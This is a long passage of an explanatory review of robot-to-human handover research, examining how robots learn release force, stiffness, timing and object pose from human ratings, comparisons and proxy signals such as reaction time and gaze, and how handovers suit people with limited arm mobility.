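These distances leave out damping and inertia, which add resistance when the hand moves fast, so the real lift at 1 metre per second is probably shorter. In slow handovers, people disliked a soft arm combined with firm fingers because the robot took 1 to 2 seconds to release the bottle, but in fast handovers they preferred that combination. The distances help explain the difference. Someone taking the bottle slowly has to keep lifting until the force is high enough to open the fingers, while a fast hand reaches that force almost at once. Kupcsik and colleagues suggest that firm fingers also make up for the person's less accurate aim when moving fast.

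How much people preferred quick handovers also depended on how fast the hand was moving. The best slow handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and shorter times within that range made little difference. When the hand was moving, contact lasted 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, and people strongly preferred the shorter times. A reward based only on how quick the handover was would not have captured this difference.

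### A robot graded by its own reward

The rise from 6.8 to 8 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the score is the estimated reward that the robot was learning to increase. The estimate is based partly on people's feedback on the newest handovers, but it could still rise for reasons other than better average settings.

One possible explanation for a rising score is that the robot experiments less as it learns. The score is an average over randomly drawn settings, and some of the early draws are odd. If the spread narrows over time, fewer handovers go badly and the average rises, even if the central settings are no better than the ones the researchers chose by hand.

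Another possible explanation is the model's starting assumption. Kupcsik and colleagues used a Gaussian process that predicts a reward of 0 before any feedback, although the lowest rating is 1. Unless they first shifted the ratings to average zero, the model would underestimate the reward for rarely tested settings, and its estimates would rise gradually as feedback accumulated. The people giving feedback may also have become better at taking the bottle, as participants in the Disney experiment seem to have done.

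A direct comparison would rule out most of these explanations. People who hadn't trained the robot could take bottles from it under the original and learned settings in random order, without knowing which was which. If the noise is 1 and the true gap is 1.2, the comparison formula predicts that they would prefer the learned settings about 80% of the time. If they chose them only 55% of the time, most of the improvement would exist only in the model's estimates. Kupcsik and colleagues report no such test, but they call their results preliminary and acknowledge that they used one object and few people.

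The recorded forces and times are useful evidence because they don't depend on the reward model. The preferred handovers had lower forces and fewer sudden changes in force. But these figures come from a few typical examples, and smooth forces are themselves a proxy for what people want.

### Twenty rounds of comparisons for a walking receiver

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their learned settings on people. Their robot hands an object to someone walking past and learns in two stages, each from a different kind of evidence.

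In the first stage, the robot learns where to move its hand from 1,000 recorded handovers between people. The receiver walked straight to the giver in 900 of them and wandered or paused in the other 100. When a new person approaches, the robot finds the recorded receivers whose paths were most similar to that person's and averages what their givers did next, giving more weight to closer matches. Its predictions were off by 55 mm on ordinary approaches and 62 mm on unusual ones, compared with 68 and 71 mm for a neural network trained on the same recordings. Like the errors in Khanna and colleagues' grip-force predictions, these errors measure only how closely the robot would imitate a human giver.

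People's preferences come in at the second stage, where the researchers tuned four settings over 20 rounds of comparisons:

| Setting | Range | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 80 to 140 | 114.3 |
| Damping | 10 to 20 | 17.1 |
| Forecasting time | 0 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Release threshold | 5 to 20 | 7.1 |

The paper gives no units, but they are presumably newtons per metre for stiffness, newton-seconds per metre for damping, seconds for forecasting time and newtons for the release threshold. Forecasting time compensates for delays in the camera and the arm by having the robot aim for where its hand should be 0.14 seconds later.

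Kim and colleagues tuned the settings together because they affect each other. A stiffer arm follows its target more closely, so it may need less forecasting. Tuning one setting at a time can miss a good combination. If a robot softens its arm but keeps the same release threshold, the person has to lift the object further before the robot lets go, and may reject a softer arm that they might have liked with a lower threshold.

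Their method uses the same comparison formula as Kupcsik and colleagues but no ratings. Twenty comparisons can't determine four numbers very precisely. If people choose the better option 76% of the time, each answer provides at most about 0.2 bits of information, so twenty answers provide about 4 bits, enough to pick one option out of roughly 17. Four settings with only three possible values each would have 81 combinations. The method can do better than this suggests because similar settings have similar rewards, and some pairs of options differ more in reward and are easier to judge. Still, the true optimum for stiffness could easily be 105 or 125 instead of 114.3.

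### What the eight participants compared

Eight people took objects from the robot under both the tuned settings and settings chosen at random from the same ranges. They preferred the tuned settings in 29 of 40 answers (72.5%). Kim and colleagues report p<.01, but they treat all 40 answers as independent even though each person gave five. The comparison formula converts this result to an average reward gap of about 0.85 times the noise.

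Random settings are a weak baseline. About 86% of random draws have a release threshold above 7.1, and the average draw is 12.5, so people usually had to pull much harder. The average forecasting time is half a second, long enough for the robot to aim well ahead of where it should be. The team's project page, also titled *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025), shows failures labelled "too fast", "too slow" and "too strong". The 29 answers are good evidence that tuning avoids such failures. To find out whether tuning beats ordinary engineering, the researchers would have to compare the tuned settings with ones an experienced engineer chose by hand.

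A separate test compared dynamic and static delivery. In dynamic delivery, people could take the object anywhere along their path. In static delivery, they entered a set area and the robot reacted once it detected their right hand. People rated dynamic delivery more comfortable, at 4.3 against 3.1 on a five-point scale, and it took an average of 3.2 seconds against 6.9. This supports letting people keep moving, but it doesn't show that the comparisons improved the four tuned settings, because the two kinds of delivery differed in much more than those settings.

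The static robot also waited 2 seconds after detecting a hand to confirm the detection. Kim and colleagues subtracted this delay from the delivery times, but participants still experienced it before rating their comfort. Some of the difference in comfort may therefore come from slow hand detection.

Neither the paper nor the project page identifies who made the 20 comparisons that produced the settings. If the researchers made them, the robot learned the preferences of people who know robots well, and the test shows that others shared them. If the eight participants made them, the same people trained and judged the robot, so the result is weaker evidence about anyone else. The comparisons could also have come from a single person. Without knowing this, readers can't tell whether 7.1 is a good release threshold for people in general or just for the people who chose it.

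The thresholds in these studies don't transfer easily between robots. Kupcsik and colleagues used feedback to arrive at a robot that waits for about 16 N before releasing a 20 N bottle, while Kim and colleagues arrived at 7.1 N, near the bottom of their range. The difference may come from the weight of the objects rather than from what people like. A person taking the heavy bottle has to take over those 16 N of weight anyway, but with a lighter object they would have to produce almost all of that force by tugging.

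### One setting for everyone, or one for each person

Kim and colleagues used one set of values for everyone. They acknowledge that this ignores differences in height, which affects how high the robot should hold the object, and in walking speed, which affects how far ahead it should forecast. *Human-Centered Learning for Human-Robot Interaction and Manipulation* (Perovic, 2025) describes a robot that instead tailors the handover to each user by learning from that user's feedback. This work dates from 2023 and tunes settings of the arm's motion. It follows a controller by Iori, Perovic and colleagues for handovers in which someone disturbs or interrupts the robot. That controller uses dynamical movement primitives, formulas that pull the arm towards a goal along a chosen path and still work if the goal moves.

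Tuning the release threshold to each person reduces average discomfort only if the robot's errors in estimating people's ideal thresholds are typically smaller than the differences between people. For example, if three people have ideal thresholds of 4, 8 and 12 N, and discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, a shared threshold of 8 N gives an average discomfort of 10.7. Personal thresholds that are typically off by 2 N lower the average to 4, but typical errors of 4 N raise it to 16.

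The experiment by Gupte and colleagues gives some idea of both quantities. Their method works like an eye test. The robot hands over the object twice with one setting changed, and the person picks a version, then compares it with a new one. If they pick the new one, the next change goes in the same direction; otherwise it reverses. Each person tuned speed, then position, then release force, which took 10 to 12 minutes and about 40 handovers.

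The 30 participants' final settings varied, but most chose a handover that was faster, closer and lower than the middle of each range. Twenty-two kept the object in the centre, and the other eight all moved it to the side of their dominant hand. A shared setting could capture these tendencies if the robot knew which hand the person uses.

Participants also tended to choose a low release force, and many said they would have gone below the 13 N minimum. The researchers had set this minimum to keep the robot from letting go by accident, which it still did four times. Because of the minimum, the final settings don't show how much people's ideal forces differ. Someone who wanted 5 N and someone who wanted 12 N would both have finished at 13 N, and a robot learning from those settings would treat their preferences as the same.

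Gupte and colleagues then asked people to pick out their own handover from a pair in which the other version differed by one or two steps in a single setting. People scored 0.75 when the speed differed, 0.58 when the release force differed and 0.53 when the position differed, where guessing would give 0.5. A step in release force was 2 N, so most people could hardly tell their own threshold from one that was 2 to 4 N away. Personal tuning is probably more useful for speed than for small changes in release force. However, the test measured recognition rather than preference, so people who couldn't pick out their own setting might still dislike a hard tug.

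*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that shakes hands with its foot and learns each person's preferred stiffness, amplitude and frequency from paired choices. After ten trials, 76% of 25 people were happy with the settings learned for them and 20% felt neutral. These ratings don't show whether the robot learned individual preferences, because people might have been equally happy with someone else's settings. A better test would give each person their own settings and someone else's, without telling them which was which. If people liked both equally, the robot would have learned what most people want and nothing particular to the individual.

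Learning which handover a person likes best also gets harder as the robot gets closer to it, because the remaining options feel alike. If two handovers differ in reward by 0.1 and the noise is 1, the person picks the better one 53% of the time. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, tried to keep the options distinct. Their method samples many motions close to what the person has liked so far, sorts them into groups and shows the person one from the middle of each group.

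Fourteen people used this method and two others to teach a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon. They also used all three methods to teach a small tabletop robot to make expressive gestures. They ranked three motions at a time. Of the two other methods, one searched around the person's favourites without spacing out the options, and the other chose the options that would teach the robot most.

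| Average score | Spaced search | Plain search | Most informative options |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Place in the person's ranking of methods (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The most informative options had a drawback similar to the one Bestick and colleagues found with informative grasps. The robot shows motions that it can't yet rank by the person's preferences, and these may all be far from what the person likes. Its estimate improves, but the person keeps seeing mediocre handovers with no sign that the robot is learning, and may well stop answering before it has learned enough.

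Dennler and colleagues combined the results for handovers and gestures because they had few participants, so the advantage for handovers alone could be larger or smaller. The questions were also about teaching the robot, which people can enjoy without getting the handover they want. Every handover motion lasted 9 seconds, so nobody could ask for a quicker one.

A robot could combine shared and personal settings by starting with the values that suited earlier users and shifting them a little with each answer from the new person, moving further from the starting values as answers accumulate. The method of Kupcsik and colleagues allows this, since the settings could depend on who is taking the bottle as well as on how fast their hand is moving. The robot would then need far fewer than 40 handovers before its first useful adjustment, if the new person resembles the earlier ones.

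## Reading comfort from reaction time, attention and posture

Answering questions about handovers interrupts people's work. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) built a robot that learns without asking them questions. It hands over a mug, calculates a score from measurements of how the person moves, and looks for the settings that give the highest score.

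Twelve people with an average age of 26 took part. None had interacted with a robot arm before. Each took a mug from the robot 50 times and put it under a coffee machine. They wore a suit with motion sensors and held down a button until they began to reach, so the researchers knew exactly when they started. At the end, participants chose the settings they had found most comfortable. The robot didn't use these choices, so the researchers could compare them with what it had learned.

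### The reward

The reward is an equal-weight average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (cognitive score + posture score + energy score) ÷ 3

The cognitive score is the average of a reaction score and an attention score. The reaction score is 1 minus the share of the robot's motion that has passed when the person starts to reach. Lagomarsino and colleagues assume that people start later when they have more to plan.

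The researchers expect discomfort and mental load to distract people, so the attention score depends on whether the person's head points at the mug. If the mug is 60 cm from the person's head and the software treats it as having a radius of 10 cm, the score is 1 when the head points within about 6 degrees of the mug and falls smoothly to 0 at about 13 degrees. People can also look at a mug by moving only their eyes, so head direction is an imperfect proxy for gaze. The reward also uses gaze as a proxy for attention and attention as a proxy for comfort.

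For posture, a joint scores 1 in the middle of its range and 0 at either limit. An elbow that bends from 0 to 150 degrees scores 1 at 75 degrees and 0.4 at 30 degrees. The software averages the scores of the right elbow and wrist and keeps the lowest average from the handover. The score assumes that the middle of the range is the most comfortable position for everyone, whereas Bestick and colleagues estimated each person's neutral posture from the grasps they chose. It also leaves out the shoulder and back, so the robot can't detect when someone has to lean forward.

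The energy score is 1 minus the energy the robot uses, as a share of what the costliest available motion uses. An invented handover shows how the scores combine:

| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Person starts to reach 2 s into a 5 s motion | Reaction 0.6 |
| Average attention to the mug | Attention 0.8 |
| Average of reaction and attention | Cognitive 0.7 |
| Worst arm posture | Posture 0.5 |
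| Robot uses 60% of the maximum energy | Energy 0.4 |
| Average of cognitive, posture and energy | Reward 0.53 |

If the same person also starts after 2 seconds when the motion takes 8 seconds, the reaction score rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the reward rises by 0.025, even though the person has done nothing differently. Dividing by the length of the motion is common in studies of joint action and makes sense for people who wait until the robot is nearly there, but it gives slower robots a higher score when people start after a fixed delay.

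### Why the robot's energy counts

Lagomarsino and colleagues include the robot's energy use in their reward for human comfort, partly because of research on how people work together. People tend to choose actions that keep the pair's total effort low, even if another action would be easier for one of them. The researchers call this acting "coefficiently".

They also worry that a robot that only minimizes the person's effort will make long, awkward movements, which could make the person uneasy. The robot uses more power as the torque and speed at its joints rise, so its energy use serves as another proxy for the person's comfort, and penalizing it discourages contorted or very fast motions.

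In the questionnaire, participants chose the more important consideration in each of a series of pairs. Their choices gave average weights of 0.33 to the cognitive score, 0.26 to posture and 0.41 to energy. But the questionnaire described energy as "the appropriateness and fluency of robot motion", and someone can want a robot to move fluently without caring how much electricity it uses. The weight of 0.41 is therefore better evidence for measuring fluency than for measuring energy.

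Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence, because a score's influence depends on how much it changes from one handover to another. If energy ranged from 0 to 0.5 across the available motions and posture only from 0.5 to 0.6, energy could change the reward by 0.17 and posture by 0.03. The robot would then mostly learn which motion took the least energy, which would be much the same for everyone.

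### Choosing among 12 combinations

The robot could turn the mug to three orientations (30, 90 or 150 degrees), hold it out at two distances (30 or 45 cm) and take 5 or 8 seconds, which makes 12 combinations. It chose among them with a bandit algorithm, which tries to find the best option without spending too many trials on the others.

The robot first tries every combination once. After that, it always picks the one with the highest value:

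value = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for combinations the robot has rarely used. In the published formula, it also depends on how much the rewards vary, up to a limit. That limit always applies in a run of only 50 handovers, so with the researchers' settings the bonus reduces to:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(number of handovers) ÷ times the robot has used this combination)

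Suppose that at handover 20 the robot is choosing between combination A, which has worked well four times, and combination B, which it has tried once.

| | Times used | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at handover 20 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.043 | 0.663 |
| B, at handover 20 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.087 | 0.677 |
| A, at handover 21 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.044 | 0.664 |
| B, at handover 21 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.062 | 0.632 |

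The robot picks B, although A has the higher average, because it has less data on B. B earns only 0.55 this time. Its average changes by the difference between the new reward and the old average, divided by the number of tries: 0.59 + (0.55 − 0.59) ÷ 2 = 0.57. B's bonus also shrinks, so the robot goes back to A.

This makes good use of a short session, but one unlucky handover can rule out a combination for good. By handover 50, a combination the robot has used once has a bonus of 0.099, while a favourite it has used 20 times has a bonus of 0.022, so the robot will not have returned to a combination whose only reward was more than about 0.08 below the favourite's average. A glance at the coffee machine can cause a gap that large, because a fall in average attention from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.083.

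The algorithm also assumes that a combination's true average reward stays the same throughout the session, but people get quicker with practice. *Meet Me where I'm Gazing* (Moon, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) found that people reached for a bottle significantly earlier in their second handover from a robot than in their first. If practice leads someone to start 30% of the way through the motion instead of 50%, the reward for any combination rises by 0.033. Only the combinations the robot is still using gain this increase, because the others keep the scores they earned when the person was new to the task. A combination that leads early can therefore stay ahead partly because the person has improved.

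### How well the robot matched people's answers

Lagomarsino and colleagues treated the value the robot used most often in the last 25 handovers as its learned value, and compared it with the person's answer.

| Setting | Options | People whose answer matched | Expected from guessing | Probability of at least this many by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 3 | 7 of 12 | 4 | 7% |
| Distance | 2 | 9 of 12 | 6 | 7% |
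| Speed | 2 | 9 of 12 | 6 | 7% |
| All settings | | 25 of 36 | 16 | 0.2% |

None of the three results is convincing alone, but together they are very unlikely to come from guessing, assuming matches on one setting are independent of matches on the others. The paper doesn't report how many people got all three settings they wanted, but the totals imply between one and seven, and guessing would give one.

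A robot could beat guessing without learning about individuals, by giving everyone the most popular setting. Even if each of the 12 participants had chosen one of the two distances by tossing a coin, the more popular distance would suit 7.4 of them on average. If most people prefer one distance, a fixed setting could match nine or more. To show that the robot had learned about individuals, the researchers would have to show that its choices matched more participants than the best single combination of settings for the whole group.

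The robot's behaviour may also have influenced the answers. By the time participants chose their preferred settings, the robot had been mostly using the ones it had learned for many minutes, and some people may have chosen what had become familiar. Asking them after the first 12 handovers, when they had experienced every combination once, would have avoided this.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the robot's success. According to the results, at least two settings converged to the stated preference for every participant, but according to the conclusion, at least one setting did so for 10 of the 12. The conclusion fits better with the researchers' remark that one participant's settings were far from what she preferred. The difference may come from the definition of convergence, which required the robot to have used the preferred value most often up to that point and at least five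 times in a row. This criterion is loose for a setting with two values, since a coin tossed 50 times has about a 55% chance of landing heads five times in a row at some point.

By this definition, convergence took 21 handovers on average, or about 7 minutes. The robot settled on a speed much less firmly than on the other settings and kept switching between 5 and 8 seconds. The researchers conclude that speed was less relevant to the robot's decisions, but this only means that speed made little difference to the reward. People may still have cared about it.

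The rewards give a more direct test of the proxy. The median reward was 10.6% higher with the learned combination than in the other handovers, but the robot had picked that combination because its rewards were high. When the robot used the settings a person said they preferred, the reward was only 4.6% higher on average (p=.07). If the reward measured what people wanted, this increase should have been clearer.

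### Two people whose behaviour misled the robot

Subject 12 made herself concentrate on the mug and did the task the same way every time, although the robot's settings were far from her preferences. Her reaction time, attention and posture therefore gave the robot almost no information about her comfort, and it learned from its own energy use instead.

Suppose her cognitive score was always 0.8 and her posture score always 0.6. A motion with an energy score of 0.2 would get an overall score of 0.53, and one with an energy score of 0.5 would get 0.63. The robot would choose the second motion, which uses less energy, and count it as an improvement for both her and itself. It can't tell someone who doesn't mind from someone who minds but carries on anyway. But it could detect that her scores hardly change from one combination to the next, and use that as a reason to ask her.

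Subject 2 was harder to detect, because his behaviour did vary with the settings, in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. He tended to get distracted and start later when the robot's motion was easier for him to read and predict. These invented numbers show the effect:

| | Start of reach | Attention | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion he finds predictable | 50% of the way through | 0.6 | 0.55 |
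| Motion he finds hard to predict | 30% of the way through | 0.9 | 0.80 |

If the posture and energy scores were equal, the predictable motion would score 0.083 lower overall, so the robot would learn to avoid it. More handovers would only increase the robot's confidence in this wrong conclusion.

People don't need to watch a robot closely if they know what it will do next, and they may watch it very closely if they are afraid it will hit them. The attention score counts close watching as comfort, whatever the reason for it. Lagomarsino and colleagues based the score on an earlier study that related people's body movements around a robot to their ratings of it. Attention and moving in time with the robot were the best predictors of a good rating, with nearly equal weights. That study also looked at eye contact and touching, and in a social encounter like that, attention may well be a sign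 of interest. A pattern across many encounters also may not hold for every person, and the mug robot relies on it holding for the one person in front of it.

### When people reach early

Other experiments suggest that the problem with reaction time goes beyond one unusual participant. In a study by Moon and colleagues, a two-armed robot gave people bottles of water and varied where it looked. When it kept its head down, people began to reach after 2.54 seconds on average. When it turned its head to the place where it would offer the bottle, they began after 1.91 seconds, slightly before the arm stopped. When it looked at that place and then up at the person's face, they began after 2.26 seconds.

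Of the 32 people who compared the robot that looked up with the one that prompted the fastest reach, 21 preferred the one that looked up. A robot that learned from reaction time alone would have dropped the glance that people liked. However, the evidence on preference is weak, because the differences among all three conditions were not significant (p=.14) and people tended to favour whichever handover came second.

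In *Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers*, Zheng, Moon and colleagues (2015) found that the robot behavior people respond to fastest is not always the one they think is best. People reached earliest when the robot looked steadily at their face. They didn't reach any faster when it moved its gaze between their face and the handover position, but they felt that this communicated the timing better. People at the dish rack also didn't find the fastest teamwork the most fluent.

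Reaching early can even make a handover harder. Moon and colleagues point out that many robots can't release an object until the arm has arrived, so someone who grabs it sooner may have to pull hard. The mug robot's reward counts an early reach as a benefit but doesn't include a penalty for the pull.

*Physiological and subjective evaluation of a human–robot object hand-over task* does not use reaction time, because handovers are so short and easy. The researchers instead recorded skin conductance, shoulder muscle activity and eye activity while seated participants took part in handovers with three robot motions. Participants' ratings favoured the motion the researchers had expected to be best, but the bodily signals only partly distinguished the three motions.

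### Signals from the eyes and the brain

Better sensors might measure a person's comfort more directly. *SensHRPS* (2025) describes an experiment on invasions of personal space that recorded heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. Gaze features and pupil width predicted discomfort best, especially at a distance of half a metre. The mug robot always worked closer than that, so these signals might be useful in handovers.

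However, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted anything below 10 as uncomfortable, so a robot trained on these labels would treat a 9 as discomfort. It would also learn any errors in the ratings, because it would be trained to predict them. Its predictions from sensor data could save people from having to answer, but they couldn't serve as independent evidence that people's answers are wrong.

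Brain signals offer another source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a robot that had to pick up a red can and put it down while a person wore electrodes on their scalp. Software used the person's brain activity to estimate the probability that they had noticed an error, such as the arm passing too close to an obstacle, and turned this estimate into a reward. Across 12 people, the robot consistently did better with this reward than with a sparse one, which gives little feedback along the way, and often did nearly as well as with a detailed one.

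A reaction to an error is easier to interpret than a glance away from a mug, but many poor handovers contain no obvious error. Someone who would have preferred the handle turned another 20 degrees may take the mug without reacting.

### A bad proxy or a bad answer

The robot had converged to the settings Subject 5 said he preferred, yet he complained that it hadn't made the mug easier to grasp. Lagomarsino and colleagues note that the available orientations evenly covered the workspace, and they take his complaint as a reason to question the reliability of self-reports.

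His answers could be consistent, because the best of the three orientations he chose from could still have been bad. The orientations were 60 degrees apart, so his ideal could have been up to 30 degrees from the nearest one. He also couldn't change the mug's height, its tilt or how the robot gripped it.

Self-reports can be unreliable, but the researchers also use them to show that the robot succeeded. If people often misstate their preferences, both the 25 matches and the 11 mismatches are weaker evidence. Suppose the robot identified everyone's true preference for distance, but a quarter of the 12 participants misreported theirs. Nine reports would then match the robot's estimates. Nine would also match if everyone reported correctly and the robot was wrong about three people, so we can't tell from the number of matches which explanation is right.

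Research in psychology doesn't clearly favour sensors over questionnaires either. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that people's performance on a reaction task was largely unrelated to their questionnaire answers. It cites a large study of impulsivity in which behavioural measures were less repeatable than self-reports, possibly because performance on a short task depends on whatever is affecting the person at that moment. The same influences could affect a handover that lasts a few seconds.

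In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, people's reported fear of a simulated height didn't correlate with their bodily responses. The paper also describes an experiment in which people walked down either a dimly lit or a well-lit path. Both groups reported similar fear, but heart rate rose by 17% on the dim path. One possible explanation is that people differ in how well they sense their own bodies. The reports may still have accurately described how afraid people felt. Similarly, a robot could raise someone's pulse without making them want it to behave differently.

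Repeating both measurements would help locate the fault. The robot could present the same two settings several times in a mixed order, each time recording the reward and asking the person which setting was better.

| Person's answers | Rewards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Consistent, but favour the other setting | The reward measures something other than the person's preference |
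| Consistent | Vary | The proxy is too noisy |
| Vary | Consistent | The self-report is unreliable, or the person doesn't care about a difference that affects the reward |
| Vary | Vary | The person may have no preference between the two |

Five repetitions would already be informative, because someone who answers at random gives the same answer all five times in only one case out of 16.

A few deliberately poor handovers at the start would test the proxy more quickly. The robot could hold the mug slightly too far from the person, with the handle turned away, and check whether the reward falls. Subject 12's reward would probably have stayed about the same except for the energy score, and subject 2's might have risen. The robot could then have given less weight to attention and reaction time for these two people, or asked them questions instead. This test only works with handovers that everyone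 would agree are bad, so a proxy could pass it and still fail to distinguish between two decent ones.

The researchers could have let subject 5 turn the mug to any angle by hand. If he had settled on one of the three orientations and still found the mug hard to grasp, the cause would have to be something other than orientation, such as the mug's height or the robot's fingers. If he had stopped halfway between two of them, both his choice among the three and his complaint would have been accurate.

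## People with limited arm movement, and givers and receivers who disagree

Many of the people in these experiments were students or other young adults, who could make up for a poor handover by stretching or bending, as the tallest participant did with HERB. A single set of values for everyone, like the one Kim and colleagues tuned, works well only if people want roughly the same thing. *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do in an online survey of 259 people, some of whom had limited arm movement.

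### Three handovers and four levels of mobility

Participants first looked at four animations of arm movement and picked the one most like their own: high, high-medium, low-medium or low mobility. Nobody examined them. They then watched three clips of about 40 seconds, each showing a different method:

- Method A holds the object 75 cm from the person's body and grips it anywhere.
- Method B holds it 50 cm away and grips it so that the part the person needs for the next task stays free.
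- Method C, which the researchers designed, also leaves that part free, but brings the object as close to the person's hand as it can while staying at least 5 cm from the hand and face.

In a simulation of the human arm, the average effort at the joints was 39 newton-metres for method A, 20 for B and 12 for C.

The researchers recruited 250 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and nine through a Scottish health charity. Participants rated each method's safety, comfort and grasp, and then chose a favourite. These counts come from the published percentages:

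| Arm mobility | People | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 179 | 42 | 132 | 5 |
| High-medium | 26 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Low-medium | 14 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Low | 31 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| All | 250 | 50 | 158 | 42 |

The paper lists 27, 18 and 35 people in the three lower groups, but its percentages give whole numbers of people only for groups of 26, 14 and 31. The difference is nine people, the same number as came from the charity, so the percentages seem to leave out the participants the researchers had recruited for their arm impairments.

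A robot that used B, the most popular method overall, for everyone would suit 158 of the 250 people (63%). Giving each group its own favourite would suit 183 (73%). The whole net gain of 25 people comes from the two groups with the least mobility, where the number who get their favourite rises from 9 to 34 out of 45. A designer who looked only at the overall improvement of ten percentage points could easily decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

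A robot that learned only from comfort ratings would make the opposite mistake and bring the object right up to everyone's hand. On average, every group rated method C the most comfortable, although the differences were not significant for the 179 people with high mobility. Only 5 of those 179 chose it as their favourite. Ardón and colleagues conclude that people who can move freely like to keep some freedom and share the effort.

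Participants judged animations of the robot, so they could see how far they would have to reach, and people with limited movement probably know well which distances are hard for them. But participants couldn't feel the object's weight or experience having a gripper a few centimetres from their hand. This could have shifted the choices of people with high mobility in either direction, since a close robot may look more or less threatening on a screen than in person. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because someone who has just identified with an animation of a stiff arm may be more inclined to pick the clip in which the arm hardly has to move.

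### What the 90.8% measures

The researchers next built a model to choose handovers for objects that weren't in the survey. It is a Markov logic network, a kind of statistical relational model, which combines rules about how things are related with a weight for each rule. A rule might link low mobility, a cylindrical object and the task of drinking to a particular handover. The model calculates:

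probability of a combination = e^(sum of weight × number of times each rule holds) ÷ total over all combinations

If the low-mobility group has one rule for each method, with weights of 0 for A, 1.6 for B and 3.2 for C, the model gives the methods probabilities of 3%, 16% and 80%. These almost exactly match the group's choices.

To use the model, a person tells the robot their mobility level and what they want to do with the object. Software identifies the object's category, shape, texture and material from a camera image. The model then predicts where and at what angle to hold the object, and which part to grip. For a new object, it uses the average pose for objects of a similar shape, so it treats a marker much like other cylinders.

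Ardón and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.8% on ten new objects, including a stapler, a bowl and a toothbrush. The survey covered only five objects, and the researchers generated 1,398 further examples for 27 others by assuming that people's preferences would follow the same distribution. They trained the model on 22 of the 32 objects and tested it on the remaining ten, but nobody said whether they liked the model's handovers. The 90.8% therefore measures how often the model reproduced the expected answers, most of which the researchers had generated themselves.

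The figure is also an average of two scores. The object's pose was right to within 5 mm and 2 degrees about 93% of the time, and the robot's grasp was right about 89% of the time. Both were right somewhere between 82% and 89% of the time, depending on how often the errors coincided.

Real people would probably be harder to predict. Always predicting each mobility group's favourite method matches only 73% of the choices in the survey, so a model could reach 90% only if the object and the task explained most of the remaining disagreement.

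### A mug for someone with a locked wrist

An object's orientation can make it hard to take, as can its distance. Suppose a robot grips a mug by the body and must choose where to point the handle, where 0 degrees is straight at the receiver and 90 degrees is to their right. Nine people with flexible wrists like the handle best at 60 degrees and can take the mug with it anywhere from 10 to 110. A tenth person can't bend or turn their wrist, so their hand stays in line with their forearm. They like the handle at 10 degrees and can't take the mug if it points beyond 20.

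The average of the ten preferences is 55 degrees. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's favourite angle, counted in tens of degrees, the robot would compare its options like this:

| Handle angle | Discomfort, each of the nine | Discomfort, tenth person | Average | People who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 degrees | 0.25 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 20 degrees | 16 | 1 | 14.5 | 10 |

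The formula strongly favours 55 degrees because it treats something the tenth person can't do as something they would merely dislike. A larger group would make this worse, because with 99 flexible people the average would be 59.5 degrees and that person's needs would barely affect it.

A robot can avoid this by ruling out every angle the person can't use before considering preferences. Method C does something similar for distance: it excludes any position more than 75 cm from the hand. But that limit is the same for everyone, and the method has no such limit for the wrist. Ardón and colleagues acknowledge that hand dexterity may vary considerably with arm impairment and leave this variation for later work.

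A single mobility level can't make up for this. Someone with a locked wrist and someone with a stiff shoulder might both choose the low-medium animation, but the first needs the handle turned and the second needs the mug brought closer.

### Limits for each joint

*Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (Lagomarsino and Tassi, 2025) instead gives each joint its own severity, from 0 for full movement to 1 for complete impairment. As severity rises, the joint's range narrows from both ends towards the person's starting posture. Suppose a healthy elbow bends from 0 to 150 degrees, the person starts at 90, and the model always allows 5 degrees of movement either way. Complete impairment would then leave a range of 85 to 95 degrees. A severity of 0.5 moves each limit halfway there, giving a range of 42.5 to 122.5 degrees.

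The robot plans its own movement together with the person's and looks for a meeting point within the limits of the person's arm movement. The researchers tested it with people who imitated arthritis in the elbow or shoulder, or a blocked wrist. Preliminary results suggest that the robot can keep the handover within the reduced range and encourage people to use each joint as far as its condition allows.

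They also argue against simply bringing the object to the person's hand. People with an impaired arm may gradually stop using it, which makes the impairment worse, and a robot that does all the reaching could contribute to this "learned non-use". If that is right, the 25 people with low mobility who chose method C may have chosen the handover that is easiest today rather than the one that would best preserve their movement. Asking people to pick a favourite clip doesn't distinguish between these aims. Someone recovering from an injury may well want the robot to make them reach a little, while someone in pain may not.

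A clinician can assess the severities, but the assessment can go out of date as the person recovers. In *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), a robot estimates the severities by holding out a mug in different places. The robot starts with 50 random guesses about how restricted the shoulder and elbow are. For each guess, it predicts the posture in which the person would reach for the mug, then gives more weight to the guesses whose predicted postures are close to the one it measures. It stops when its estimates have been precise enough for three handovers in a row, or after 25 handovers.

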